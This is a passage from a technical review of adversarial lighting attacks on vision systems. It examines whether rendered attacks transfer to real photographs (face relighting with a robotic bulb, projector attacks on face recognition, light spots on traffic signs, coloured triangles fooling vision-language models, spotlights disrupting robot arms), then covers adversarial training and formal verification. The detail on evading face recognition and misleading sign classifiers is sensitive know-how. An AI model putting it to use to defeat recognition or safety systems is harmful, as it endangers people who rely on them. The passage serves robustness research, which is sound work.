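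*RenderAttack* borrows from differentiable material rendering, using the graphs that artists build to generate textures as a source of new image distortions. It is further from an adversarial material than its name suggests, because it changes a picture rather than an object in a scene.

No later attack seems to have varied an object's gloss or roughness alone, so Zeng and colleagues' low success rates remain the main evidence on material. Those rates don't separate the effect of gloss from that of overall reflectance. A better test would be to render curved, glossy objects under a detailed environment map, let the attacker change only the roughness and highlight strength, and compare the results with random settings in the same range. With only two numbers to vary, a researcher could try a hundred values of each and find the worst case almost exactly, without computing gradients.

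## Whether results from rendered light hold for real photographs

Success rates for attacks that change the light over a whole object come from rendered scenes or photographs relit by software. Nobody seems to have lit a range of real objects with the optimised light and counted the classifier's errors. The closest attempt used one volunteer's face and reproduced about 30% of the attack's effect.

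### What a full test would involve

A full transfer test would have five steps:

1. Scan a real object, render it under the laboratory's lighting, and check that the classifier labels both the render and a photograph correctly.
2. Optimise a light in the renderer, within a stated limit.
3. Reproduce that light around the real object with lamps, and photograph the object.
4. Do the same with a random light that changes the picture by a similar amount.
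5. Repeat with many objects, and ask people to name the object in each photograph.

This gives four error rates. Let $A_r$ and $B_r$ be the rates under optimised and random light in the renders, and $A_p$ and $B_p$ the same rates in the photographs. The share of the optimiser's advantage that survives is

$$T=\frac{A_p-B_p}{A_r-B_r}$$

In Liu and colleagues' limited attack, $A_r$ is 61.0% and $B_r$ is 9.1%. If the corresponding rates in photographs were 30% and 10%, $T$ would be 0.39. If they were 61% under both lights, $T$ would be zero, and the renderer would have contributed nothing. With 75 objects, the number Liu and colleagues used, each photographed once under each light, a gap between 30% and 10% would be about three standard errors.

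Neither founding study tested its attacks in real photographs. Liu and colleagues wrote that photographs under adversarial light would have been ideal, but their projector covered only a fixed range of directions, so they photographed oranges under other lights to test a defence. Zeng and colleagues called their rendering model "admittedly imperfect" and left real-world tests to later work. Both studies attacked downloaded 3D models, so a full test would have to start with new scans of real objects.

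The difficulties that Hull and colleagues describe for physical attacks are mostly in manufacturing. A mesh has to be watertight to be 3D-printed, and covering a large surface with a printed texture is expensive. A lighting attack avoids these problems, but it depends heavily on how well the renderer predicts a photograph.

### Where a render and a photograph differ

Liu and colleagues' renderer leaves out cast shadows and light that bounces between surfaces. Take a fold in a shirt, where the surrounding cloth blocks half of the incoming light. Under even light, the renderer makes the fold as bright as the rest of the shirt. A real fold receives half the direct light, plus some that the surrounding cloth reflects into it. If $\rho$ is the albedo and also the brightness of the open cloth, the fold's brightness $B$ satisfies

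$$B=\rho\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12B\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad B=\frac{\rho}{2-\rho}$$

For a red shirt with an albedo of 0.9 in red and 0.1 in green, the fold loses 9% of its red light and 47% of its green. It looks darker and a deeper red, but the renderer shows neither effect. Repainting the 3D model to match one photograph would stop helping once the light moved, because the shadows would move too.

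Gloss causes larger errors, but over smaller areas. Smooth plastic reflects about 4% of the light that hits it head-on, as a mirror would. If a lamp 10 centimetres wide shines from a metre away, its reflection is about 32 times as bright as the surrounding plastic, assuming a matte albedo of 0.5. The reflection will probably saturate the camera, but a matte renderer leaves it out. Zeng and colleagues' formula includes gloss but not shadows. Neither renderer handles light that enters a material and comes out somewhere else. Liu and colleagues mention that this makes milk and human skin hard to render, and that simple renderers make them look like plastic.

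The 3D model can be wrong. If a lamp shines on a patch of the surface at 60 degrees to the normal and an error in the scan changes that angle by five degrees, the patch's predicted brightness is off by about 15%. Artists sometimes paint shadows into a model's texture, and those shadows stay in place when the light moves.

A camera's automatic exposure compensates for changes in overall brightness, and its automatic white balance compensates for an overall tint. If the attacker doubles every light, the camera can halve its exposure and produce the same picture. An attack that relies on dimming or tinting the whole scene could therefore work in the renderer but fail in front of a camera. Baek and colleagues found that camera settings alone can ruin accuracy, so a badly matched exposure could also cause errors unrelated to the attack.

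Cameras also compress brightness, storing roughly its 1/2.2 power. Raising the light on a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the stored value by 0.13, but raising it on a bright pixel from 0.7 to 0.8 changes the value by only 0.05. A renderer that treats stored values as proportional to light predicts the same change in both cases, so its derivatives are wrong. Keeping the camera's settings fixed gives a cleaner test of the renderer, but a real attacker usually can't control them, so an experimenter who cares about security should also test with automatic settings.

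### Light that no lamp can emit

If the coefficients for band 0 and for the band 1 function along the $z$ axis are both 1 and all the others are 0, the light is negative over 21% of the sphere, so no arrangement of lamps can produce it exactly.

Lamps can still come fairly close to the impossible light. Three equal lamps at right angles to one another, placed symmetrically around the $z$ axis, give the first nine coefficients in exactly the same proportions, because their contributions to band 2 cancel out. On a matte object without cast shadows, the result differs from the impossible light by at most about 14% of the peak brightness.

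Optimising the lamps directly would avoid the problem. With lamps in fixed directions $\omega_j$ and intensities $a_j\ge0$, the coefficients and the attacker's derivatives are

$$U_{l,m}=\sum_j a_j\,Y_l^m(\omega_j),\qquad
\frac{\partial C}{\partial a_j}=\sum_{l,m}\frac{\partial C}{\partial U_{l,m}}\,Y_l^m(\omega_j)$$

After each step, the program sets any negative intensity to zero, so every light it finds is physically possible. Liu and colleagues' renderer already supplies everything on the right-hand side, so the calculation needs only one extra multiplication.

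Real lamps and projectors also distort the lighting that the program specifies. In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) used a cheap projector to fool classifiers on camera images of real objects. The projector's output wasn't proportional to its input, and different parts of the scene responded differently to each colour. Standard attacks didn't work until the calculation included a calibrated model of the projector and camera.

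Optimisation makes all of these errors more damaging because it tends to select lights whose effect the renderer overestimates. Suppose the renderer's prediction of how strongly a light will mislead the classifier is the true effect plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. A light chosen for its large predicted effect then has, on average, only half that effect in reality. Random lights don't have this bias, so the success rate under optimised light should fall by more than the random baseline when the experiment moves from renders to photographs.

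### A face lit by a bulb on a robotic arm

*Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) came closest to a full test. A face recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists measures how alike the faces are, with a maximum of 1. The attack searches for lighting that lowers the similarity between one picture of a person and other pictures of the same person.

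It uses a physical model of the scene, a matte face under nine spherical-harmonic coefficients. Software estimates the normals $N$ and the original light $L$ from the photograph. If $f(N,L)$ is the light reaching each point, then the picture under a new light $\hat L$ is

$$\hat I=\frac{f(N,\hat L)}{f(N,L)}\,I$$

The albedo cancels out, so the attacker doesn't need to work out the skin's colour. If the light on a cheek rises from 0.5 to 0.75, a pixel value of 0.4 becomes 0.6. But the formula can't remove an existing shadow beside the nose or add a new one. Dividing by the original light also amplifies errors where that light was very weak.

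The attack adjusts the nine coefficients in ten steps, each within a limit $\varepsilon$ of its starting value. Zhang and colleagues score the results by the chance that two pictures of the same person look more alike to the network than two pictures of different people. A perfect network scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They computed the light against a network called FaceNet and also tried it on another, ArcFace. These are the scores for faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs:

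| Limit $\varepsilon$ | FaceNet, random light | FaceNet, optimised light | ArcFace, random light | ArcFace, same optimised light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| 0.2 | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.940 | 0.917 |
| 0.4 | 0.993 | 0.895 | 0.926 | 0.839 |
| 0.8 | 0.951 | 0.725 | 0.877 | 0.730 |

Small changes of light have little effect, but at the larger limits optimised light does far more harm than random light, and much of the harm carries over to ArcFace. The optimised light was most effective from four positions around the centre of the face and, at the larger limits, from below. Faces rarely receive much light from below in everyday life. Part of the gap between optimised and random light may come from the random baseline, because Zhang and colleagues applied the random lights with a neural relighting program instead of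 the formula.

For the physical test, the researchers photographed a volunteer under natural light with a fixed camera and computed an adversarial light for that picture. Nine coefficients described this light, and the researchers had to reproduce it with one bulb. To work out where to put the bulb, they rendered a ball under the target light. The brightest spot on the ball shows the direction the bulb should shine from, and the size of the rings of equal brightness around it indicates the distance. A robotic arm moved the bulb, and software estimated the light in each new camera frame, until a ball rendered under the estimated light matched the target ball.

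The volunteer's similarity to a reference picture was 0.7099 under the original light. It fell to 0.3107 in the computed relighting and to 0.5896 in the photograph taken under the bulb. The drop in the photograph was 0.120, which is 30% of the 0.399 drop in the computed relighting.

FaceNet's scores for the computed picture and the photograph are far apart, even though the two look very similar. Zhang and colleagues take the visual similarity as a sign that the light is reproducible, but looking alike to a person may not be enough to show that. Using a single bulb probably explains some of the difference in scores. The attack tended to produce light from one main direction, as a bulb does, but one bulb can't match every set of nine coefficients. The nose and brow also cast shadows that the formula leaves out.

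The result also comes from only one face, so it can't provide an error rate, and a similarity of 0.5896 might still count as a match, depending on the system's threshold. Random relighting lowered the score only slightly, but the procedure doesn't have the arm reproduce a random light. Switching from natural light to a bulb might lower the similarity somewhat wherever the bulb is. If a randomly placed bulb gave 0.65, for example, only half of the physical drop would be due to the optimisation.

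### Patterns projected onto faces

*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a person's identity from cameras, separates attacks that cast a pattern onto a face from attacks that change the surrounding light, and puts Zhang and colleagues' work in the second group. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) belongs in the first group. The attacker uses a small projector to cast a computed image onto their own face, either to avoid recognition or to pass for someone else. The paper's preliminary experiments covered 50 people, many more than any test of changed light.

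Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, attacked scanners that measure the shape of a face. (They are not the Li and colleagues who built the edge-sampling renderer, nor those who dimmed the lights on a navigating robot.) Such a scanner projects stripes onto the face and works out the depth of each point from how the stripes shift. One common kind takes $N$ pictures, moving the stripes a little each time, and computes an angle at each pixel from the brightnesses $I_0$ to $I_{N-1}$:

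$$\varphi=\tan^{-1}\frac{\sum_n I_n\sin(2\pi n/N)}{\sum_n I_n\cos(2\pi n/N)}$$

A steady lamp in the room adds the same amount to every $I_n$. The sines and the cosines each sum to zero over a full cycle, so the lamp's contribution cancels. Ordinary changes of light therefore don't affect this scanner unless they saturate the camera, and an attacker has to interfere with the stripes.

Li and colleagues did so by altering the patterns that the scanner projects. They also attacked a scanner that needs only one striped picture, using a second projector to add noise. To compute the noise, they put a physical model of the scene inside the search:

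$$I(x)=a(x)\,n(x)\cdot\big(s_1(x)+s_2(x)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the skin's reflectance, $n$ is the surface normal, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the light from the two projectors. The equation is the standard matte model, although Li and colleagues stress that skin is translucent and reflects light in a complicated way. A neural network estimates the reflectance and normals.

They took more care over the equipment, correcting for the projectors' response curve because ignoring it would lower the success rate. The projectors turned an input $u$ between 0 and 1 into an output of roughly $\frac12\left[\tanh(\gamma(2u-1))+1\right]$. If $\gamma$ were 1.5, an input of 0.75 would produce 0.82, and an input of 0 (black) would still produce 0.05. They also averaged the attack over random turns and shifts of the head. The physical set-up used home projectors and an industrial camera that took pictures from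 about 1.5 metres away.

On average, the attacks made the system fail to recognise the person 95% of the time and mistake them for a randomly chosen other person 47% of the time. These averages combine simulated and physical attacks, so they don't show how much effectiveness was lost between simulation and a real face. The projectors also had a resolution of 1600 × 1200, or 1.9 million adjustable points, which makes the method close to a pixel attack carried out with light. The results suggest that a simple matte model can be good enough to design a detailed pattern for skin with a calibrated projector, but they don't show whether soft lighting described by nine coefficients would work as well.

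### Spots of light on signs and household objects

Sunlight, or a person with a flashlight or mirror, can put a bright spot on a traffic sign. In *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched for circular spots that make a classifier misread the sign. The attacker chooses only the circle's centre and radius, and needs access only to the classifier's output scores.

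The search uses a neural network instead of a physical model of the scene. The network takes a picture of the sign and the outline of the spot, and predicts what the light will add to the picture. For the digital experiments, Hsiao and colleagues trained it on brightness changes they had made by hand to four pictures of each type of sign. For the physical experiments, they filmed each scene with and without the light, found the lit area by comparing the colours in the two videos, and trained the network further on the result. The network therefore learned how that particular sign responds to that particular lamp, including glossy reflections, without any surface normals or albedo.

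In the digital tests on American and German signs, between 71.9% and 99.2% of the attacks succeeded after 400 queries to the classifier. Forty queries often worked nearly as well. On German signs at night, attacks on one network succeeded in 93.8% of cases after 40 queries and 97.5% after 400, which suggests that a spot in almost any sensible place would have fooled it.

Hsiao and colleagues write that the attack remained effective against all the real signs they evaluated. This isn't an error rate, because a sign could count as vulnerable even if the classifier misread it in only some photographs.

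*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) finds its coloured triangle through a search that uses even less physics. A genetic algorithm lays half-transparent triangles over the photograph, without any model of the scene. To carry out the attack, the researchers used a protractor to cut the chosen triangle out of paper, then held it in front of a flashlight with a sheet of coloured plastic. A flashlight can't produce every colour a screen can show, so they photographed the plastic with the target camera beforehand and started the search from that colour.

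Laying a colour over a picture and shining it on an object are different operations. A half-transparent blue triangle over a white wall lowers the wall's red value from 0.9 to 0.45, but a blue flashlight can't remove red light from the wall. The overlay makes a black backpack too bright, because it adds a strong blue where the real cloth would absorb most of the flashlight's light. The search doesn't account for either error, and it may well select triangles that depend on them.

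The physical tests used household objects that the researchers could find from COCO's 80 categories. A phone on a tripod filmed each one for five to seven seconds. Under the triangle, one model described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink", and others mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. For the classification examples, the paper reports the share of video frames the model misclassified. The frames are nearly identical, so a high share shows that the error is stable, not that it would happen with other objects. The paper shows selected successful frames and reports no overall physical success rate or result for a randomly placed triangle.

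The models also ranked differently in the physical examples. OpenAI's CLIP was the easiest of the four to fool in the digital test and EVA-CLIP the hardest, but in the physical examples EVA-CLIP had one of the higher failure rates and OpenAI's model one of the lower ones. With so few objects, this could easily be chance, but it's a reason not to treat the digital percentages as predictions of physical failure rates.

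These attacks on signs and household objects make it very likely that a well-placed patch of light can cause errors in real photographs. None of them computed the light using normals, albedo and spherical harmonics, so they don't show whether light computed that way would also cause errors.

### Using photographs instead of a renderer

There is a way to study adversarial light on real objects that avoids most of the mismatches. Light adds up: if an object looks like $I_1$ under one lamp and $I_2$ under another, then under both lamps it looks like $I_1+I_2$, as long as the pictures store brightness without compression or saturation. An experimenter can photograph the object once under each of, say, 25 lamps and compute its appearance under any mixture:

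$$I=\sum_{j=1}^{25}a_j\,I_j,\qquad \frac{\partial I}{\partial a_j}=I_j,\qquad a_j\ge0$$

The derivative of the image with respect to a lamp's intensity is the photograph taken under that lamp. The photographs already include shadows, highlights, bounced light and the translucency of skin, and no light can be negative. Murmann and colleagues' indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lights, could be used for a first attempt without a laboratory.

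The experimenter would then switch on the chosen mixture and take one more photograph as a check. For the missing comparison, the experimenter would run the same search on a render of the same object under the same lamps. If the lighting found using photographs fooled the classifier but the lighting found using the renderer did not, the renderer would be the cause of the failure. If both failed, real objects under real lamps would be harder to attack than one would expect from the 61.0% figure.

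## Whether training on adversarial lighting helps

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to a network's training data so that the network learns to classify them. When Liu and colleagues did this with adversarial lighting, accuracy on photographs of real oranges rose from 4.6% to 65.8%. More than half of that gain came from adding renders under random light, before any lighting was optimised to fool the network. Varying the light too widely can also do harm, as when a robot-control model became robust to coloured spotlights by ignoring colour.

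### The orange experiment

Liu and colleagues trained 16-layer networks called WideResNets on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 categories, including oranges. They trained some networks on these photographs alone. For others, they added 100 images of oranges, rendered under either random or adversarial light, to every epoch (one pass through the training data). The renders showed 3D models of oranges from ten directions, against five plain backgrounds ranging from black to white.

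The random lighting came from randomly shifting each lighting coefficient by up to 0.5 in either direction, with new shifts every epoch. The adversarial lighting came from attacking the network in its current state, in steps of 0.05, until the network made a mistake or 30 steps had passed. Small changes were enough to fool the network early in training, but later the attack required dramatic changes and sometimes failed.

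The test set was 500 photographs of real oranges under varied but non-adversarial light from a projector. The accuracies in each row are averages over five networks.

| Training data | Accuracy on orange photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and renders under random light | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and renders under adversarial light | 65.8% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-100's own test pictures stayed near 77% in all three cases.

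Adding renders under random light accounted for 35.8 of the 61.2 points gained, and optimising the light accounted for the other 25.4. The variety of the light may explain little of the 35.8 points, because these networks were also the first to see rendered oranges on plain backgrounds. Training another group of networks on renders under one ordinary light would separate the two effects. Liu and colleagues also give no accuracy for the same oranges in ordinary room light, so the 4.6% could be due as much to the camera or the background as to the projector.

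The 25.4 points are better evidence for adversarial training, but the two kinds of light may have differed in strength. Adversarial light was allowed thirty steps of 0.05, and the paper's wording leaves unclear whether 0.05 was the change in each coefficient or the length of the whole step. If it was the change in each coefficient, the steps add up to 1.5 per coefficient, so adversarial light could go three times as far as random light, and drawing random lights from a wider range might have closed part of the gap. If it was the length of the whole step, adversarial light could go no further than random light typically did, counting only the 27 coefficients that matter on a matte object.

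A more serious problem is that every test photograph shows an orange, so a network that labelled everything "orange" would score 100%. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at 77%, which rules out a bias that extreme but not a milder one. Wrongly labelling 50 more of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test pictures "orange" would lower accuracy by at most half a point.

The renders raise the share of oranges in the training data only from 1.0% to 1.2%, which is too little to create much bias by itself. But a network could learn to classify any single round object on a plain background as an orange. Adversarial renders would strengthen that tendency more than random ones, because the network keeps misclassifying them and training adjusts the network in response to its errors. Photographing apples and pears, which are also CIFAR-100 categories, under the same projector would show how often the networks misclassify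 them as oranges.

### Random and adversarial light on photographs of rooms

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, made a better-controlled comparison. They used Murmann and colleagues' indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lights, to train a generator $g$ that redraws a photograph $x$ under different light. A list $z$ of 256 numbers selects the light, and the attacker may choose any picture in the set

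$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\|z\|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

This resembles a parametric norm-ball, except that the parameters are learned from photographs and have no physical meaning. The task was to label the material at each pixel, such as fabric or plastic. The table gives accuracy on 30 new scenes. The half range is the median distance of real lighting changes from the generator's centre, and the full range covers all these changes.

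| Training | Ordinary changes of light | Worst light, half range | Worst light, full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2% | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| Real photographs under all lights | 45.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Random light from the generator | 41.5% | 35.5% | 24.7% |
| Adversarial light from the generator | 41.7% | 39.4% | 35.4% |

The last two rows are the closest match to Liu and colleagues' random and adversarial renders, since both use the same generator. Optimising the light added 10.7 points under the worst light but only 0.2 points under ordinary changes of light, where Liu and colleagues found a gain of 25.4 points. Training on real photographs taken under varied light gave the best result under ordinary changes, at 45.2%.

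Training on adversarial light makes sense if an attack is expected, but collecting more photographs would work better if the only concern is changes in weather and time of day. The advantage against attacks may be smaller than it looks, because the test attack used the same generator as the training. At full range, some of the adversarial lights cast dark shadows over the objects, so even a perfect network would lose some accuracy.

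### The robot that ignored colour

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) attacked models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The attacker aims one spotlight at the workspace and chooses its hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and beam width, which stay the same in every episode.

The search needs no derivatives. It tries 300 settings, choosing the first 50 at random and each later one based on the results so far. A setting scores highly if it makes the arm stray from its normal path, finish far from where it should, or fail the task.

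The main target was SmolVLA, a fairly small model, tested on three groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Watanabe and colleagues also trained a version with simple colour augmentation, which randomly rotated the hue of the training pictures by up to 180 degrees either way, multiplied saturation by up to 4 and brightness by 0.2 to 3, and varied contrast and sharpness a little. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

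| Tasks | Colour augmentation | Normal light | Random spotlights | Optimised spotlight | Greyscale pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | No | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Yes | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| LIBERO-Object | No | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | Yes | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-10 | No | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
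| LIBERO-10 | Yes | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% | 47.8% |

Random spotlights produced most of the loss that the optimised spotlight did in the original model, as one would expect with only six controls. On LIBERO-Spatial, they produced 81% of it.

Colour augmentation seems to remove the problem almost completely, but the augmented model had stopped using colour. The last column shows that it does equally well on greyscale pictures. This doesn't lower its benchmark score, because the tasks rarely require telling apart objects that differ only in colour.

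Watanabe and colleagues then built a task that depends on color. A real robot arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, identical in shape, as instructed. An easier task had only a red ball. They also tested their own method, ChromaGuard, which uses the same augmentation but never changes the hue. They chose the spotlight that worked best on the real robot from a short list of candidates found in simulation.

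| SmolVLA's training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Two balls, normal light | Two balls, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Simple colour augmentation | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

With simple augmentation and normal light, the robot succeeded in 39 of 80 trials with two balls and grasped the wrong ball in 37 others. It had learned to pick up balls well but was choosing between them at random. With ChromaGuard, it succeeded in 76 trials and never grasped the wrong ball.

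Watanabe and colleagues call ChromaGuard adversarial training, but it draws changes at random from a wide range rather than optimising them. They write down the adversarial objective but find it too computationally demanding to solve. When they narrowed the range of changes in brightness and saturation, success under the spotlight fell from 88.8% to 45.0%.

ChromaGuard's results were much weaker on a second model, $\pi_{0.5}$, which picked the right ball 41 times and the wrong one 39 times in normal light. This model was already close to chance without any augmentation. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that this comes from its earlier training, and ChromaGuard, which only avoids destroying colour information, did not correct it.

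Keeping the hue fixed is an odd way to prepare for coloured lamps, but it probably works here because the balls have strong colours. Suppose a lamp gives twice as much red light as green or blue. A blue ball that reflects 10% of red and green light and 80% of blue shifts in hue by only about nine degrees, while a white ball turns pink. Fixing the hue during training might therefore work less well for a robot that sorts white and pastel objects.

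### When invariance costs information

If the allowed changes can make two scenes with different correct answers look identical, no network can be right about both. For example, rotating the hue by 120 degrees turns a red ball green and a blue ball red. If a training example for "pick up the red ball" has a blue ball beside the red one, the rotated version shows the arm reaching for a green ball with a red one beside it. After enough such examples, the model's best strategy is to ignore colour.

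Real light rarely causes this much confusion. A lamp would have to emit 64 times as much blue light as red to make a ball that reflects 80% of red light and 10% each of green and blue look the way the blue ball does in white light.

In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) used this difference to design a gentler augmentation. They multiply a picture's red, green and blue values by the colour of a glowing body at a random temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, which covers much of the range from warm lamps to blue sky. They tested it on networks that learn without labels by giving altered copies of the same picture similar internal descriptions, which a simple classifier then uses.

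| Augmentation | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 41.93% | 36.47% |
| Standard colour changes, with some greyscale | 59.93% | 30.00% |
| Realistic light colours, with brightness and contrast | 47.31% | 42.75% |
| Both descriptions side by side | 63.54% | 51.66% |

On 32 × 32 pixel pictures, standard colour changes help with CIFAR-100, where shape matters more, but make flower recognition worse than no colour changes. At 224 × 224, they raised flower accuracy from 90.29% to 93.16%, perhaps because petal shape and texture were then visible. How much ignoring colour hurts accuracy therefore depends on what else in the picture could identify the object.

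### Proofs over a range of lighting

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no light within a limit fools a network, since a failed attack doesn't prove this. Most verifiers accept limits on pixels, so researchers add a layer in front of the network that converts a few lighting values into pixels. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, used such layers to represent colour shifts and simple lighting adjustments. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) verified a classifier on 1,145 pictures against changes such as uniform brightening.

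Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, let brightness vary smoothly across the picture. A bias field multiplies each pixel's value by one polynomial in the pixel's position and adds another. Each third-order polynomial has 16 coefficients. For a given picture, the new pixel values are linear in these coefficients, so an ordinary network layer can compute the new values from them.

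The verifier then has to bound the network's output over all allowed coefficients. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every unit, layer by layer, which works badly for light. Take two pixels of 0.6 and 0.5, and let a shared brightness change $a$ move both by up to 0.1. A unit that subtracts the second from the first always gives 0.1. But the simple method treats the pixels as independent, with ranges of 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.6, and concludes that the difference could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. Symbolic propagation keeps $a$ in the formulas, so it cancels:

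$$(0.6+a)-(0.5+a)=0.1$$

Henriksen and Lomuscio also trained with these tighter bounds, which raised certified robustness by up to 31% over training with the simple bounds. An earlier verifier, in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021), handled networks with up to 11 million parameters.

A bias field brightens whole regions of the picture, whichever way the surfaces in them face. It has no surface normals, so it isn't a physical model of light. On a ball the result can resemble lamplight, but on a pleated skirt it looks very different.

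Wong and Kolter obtained a guarantee for their learned lights by adding random noise to $z$ and letting the network vote over many noisy versions. If one answer wins a share $p$ of the votes, no change in $z$ shorter than

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can overturn it, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With their noise of 6.90, covering half of the real lighting changes takes about 86% of the votes. The network had certifiably correct answers for 12.4% of pixels at that range. The guarantee covers only lights that the generator can draw.

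No published proof seems to use a physical model of light, although Liu and colleagues' renderer would suit one well. Its pixels are linear in the lighting coefficients, so it could be added to the network as a layer whose weights are the derivatives that the attack already computes. Verifiers also accept limits like the one of 0.1 on each coefficient. The share of cases that a verifier couldn't prove safe would be an upper limit on the success rate of any lighting attack, and the 61.0% found by search is a lower limit. ResNet-101, the network behind that figure, has about 44 million parameters, so a first attempt might need a smaller network.

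The same method could use photographs of an object under one lamp at a time instead of a renderer. The photographs would be the added layer's weights, and a proof would cover every mixture of the lamps within the chosen limits.

Surface normals and camera position are harder, because pixels don't depend on them linearly. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds all the images that a Gaussian-splatting scene can produce when the camera or scene is uncertain. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) bounds the pixels directly for a moving camera, and its tests found systematic weaknesses to this motion in standard benchmark networks.
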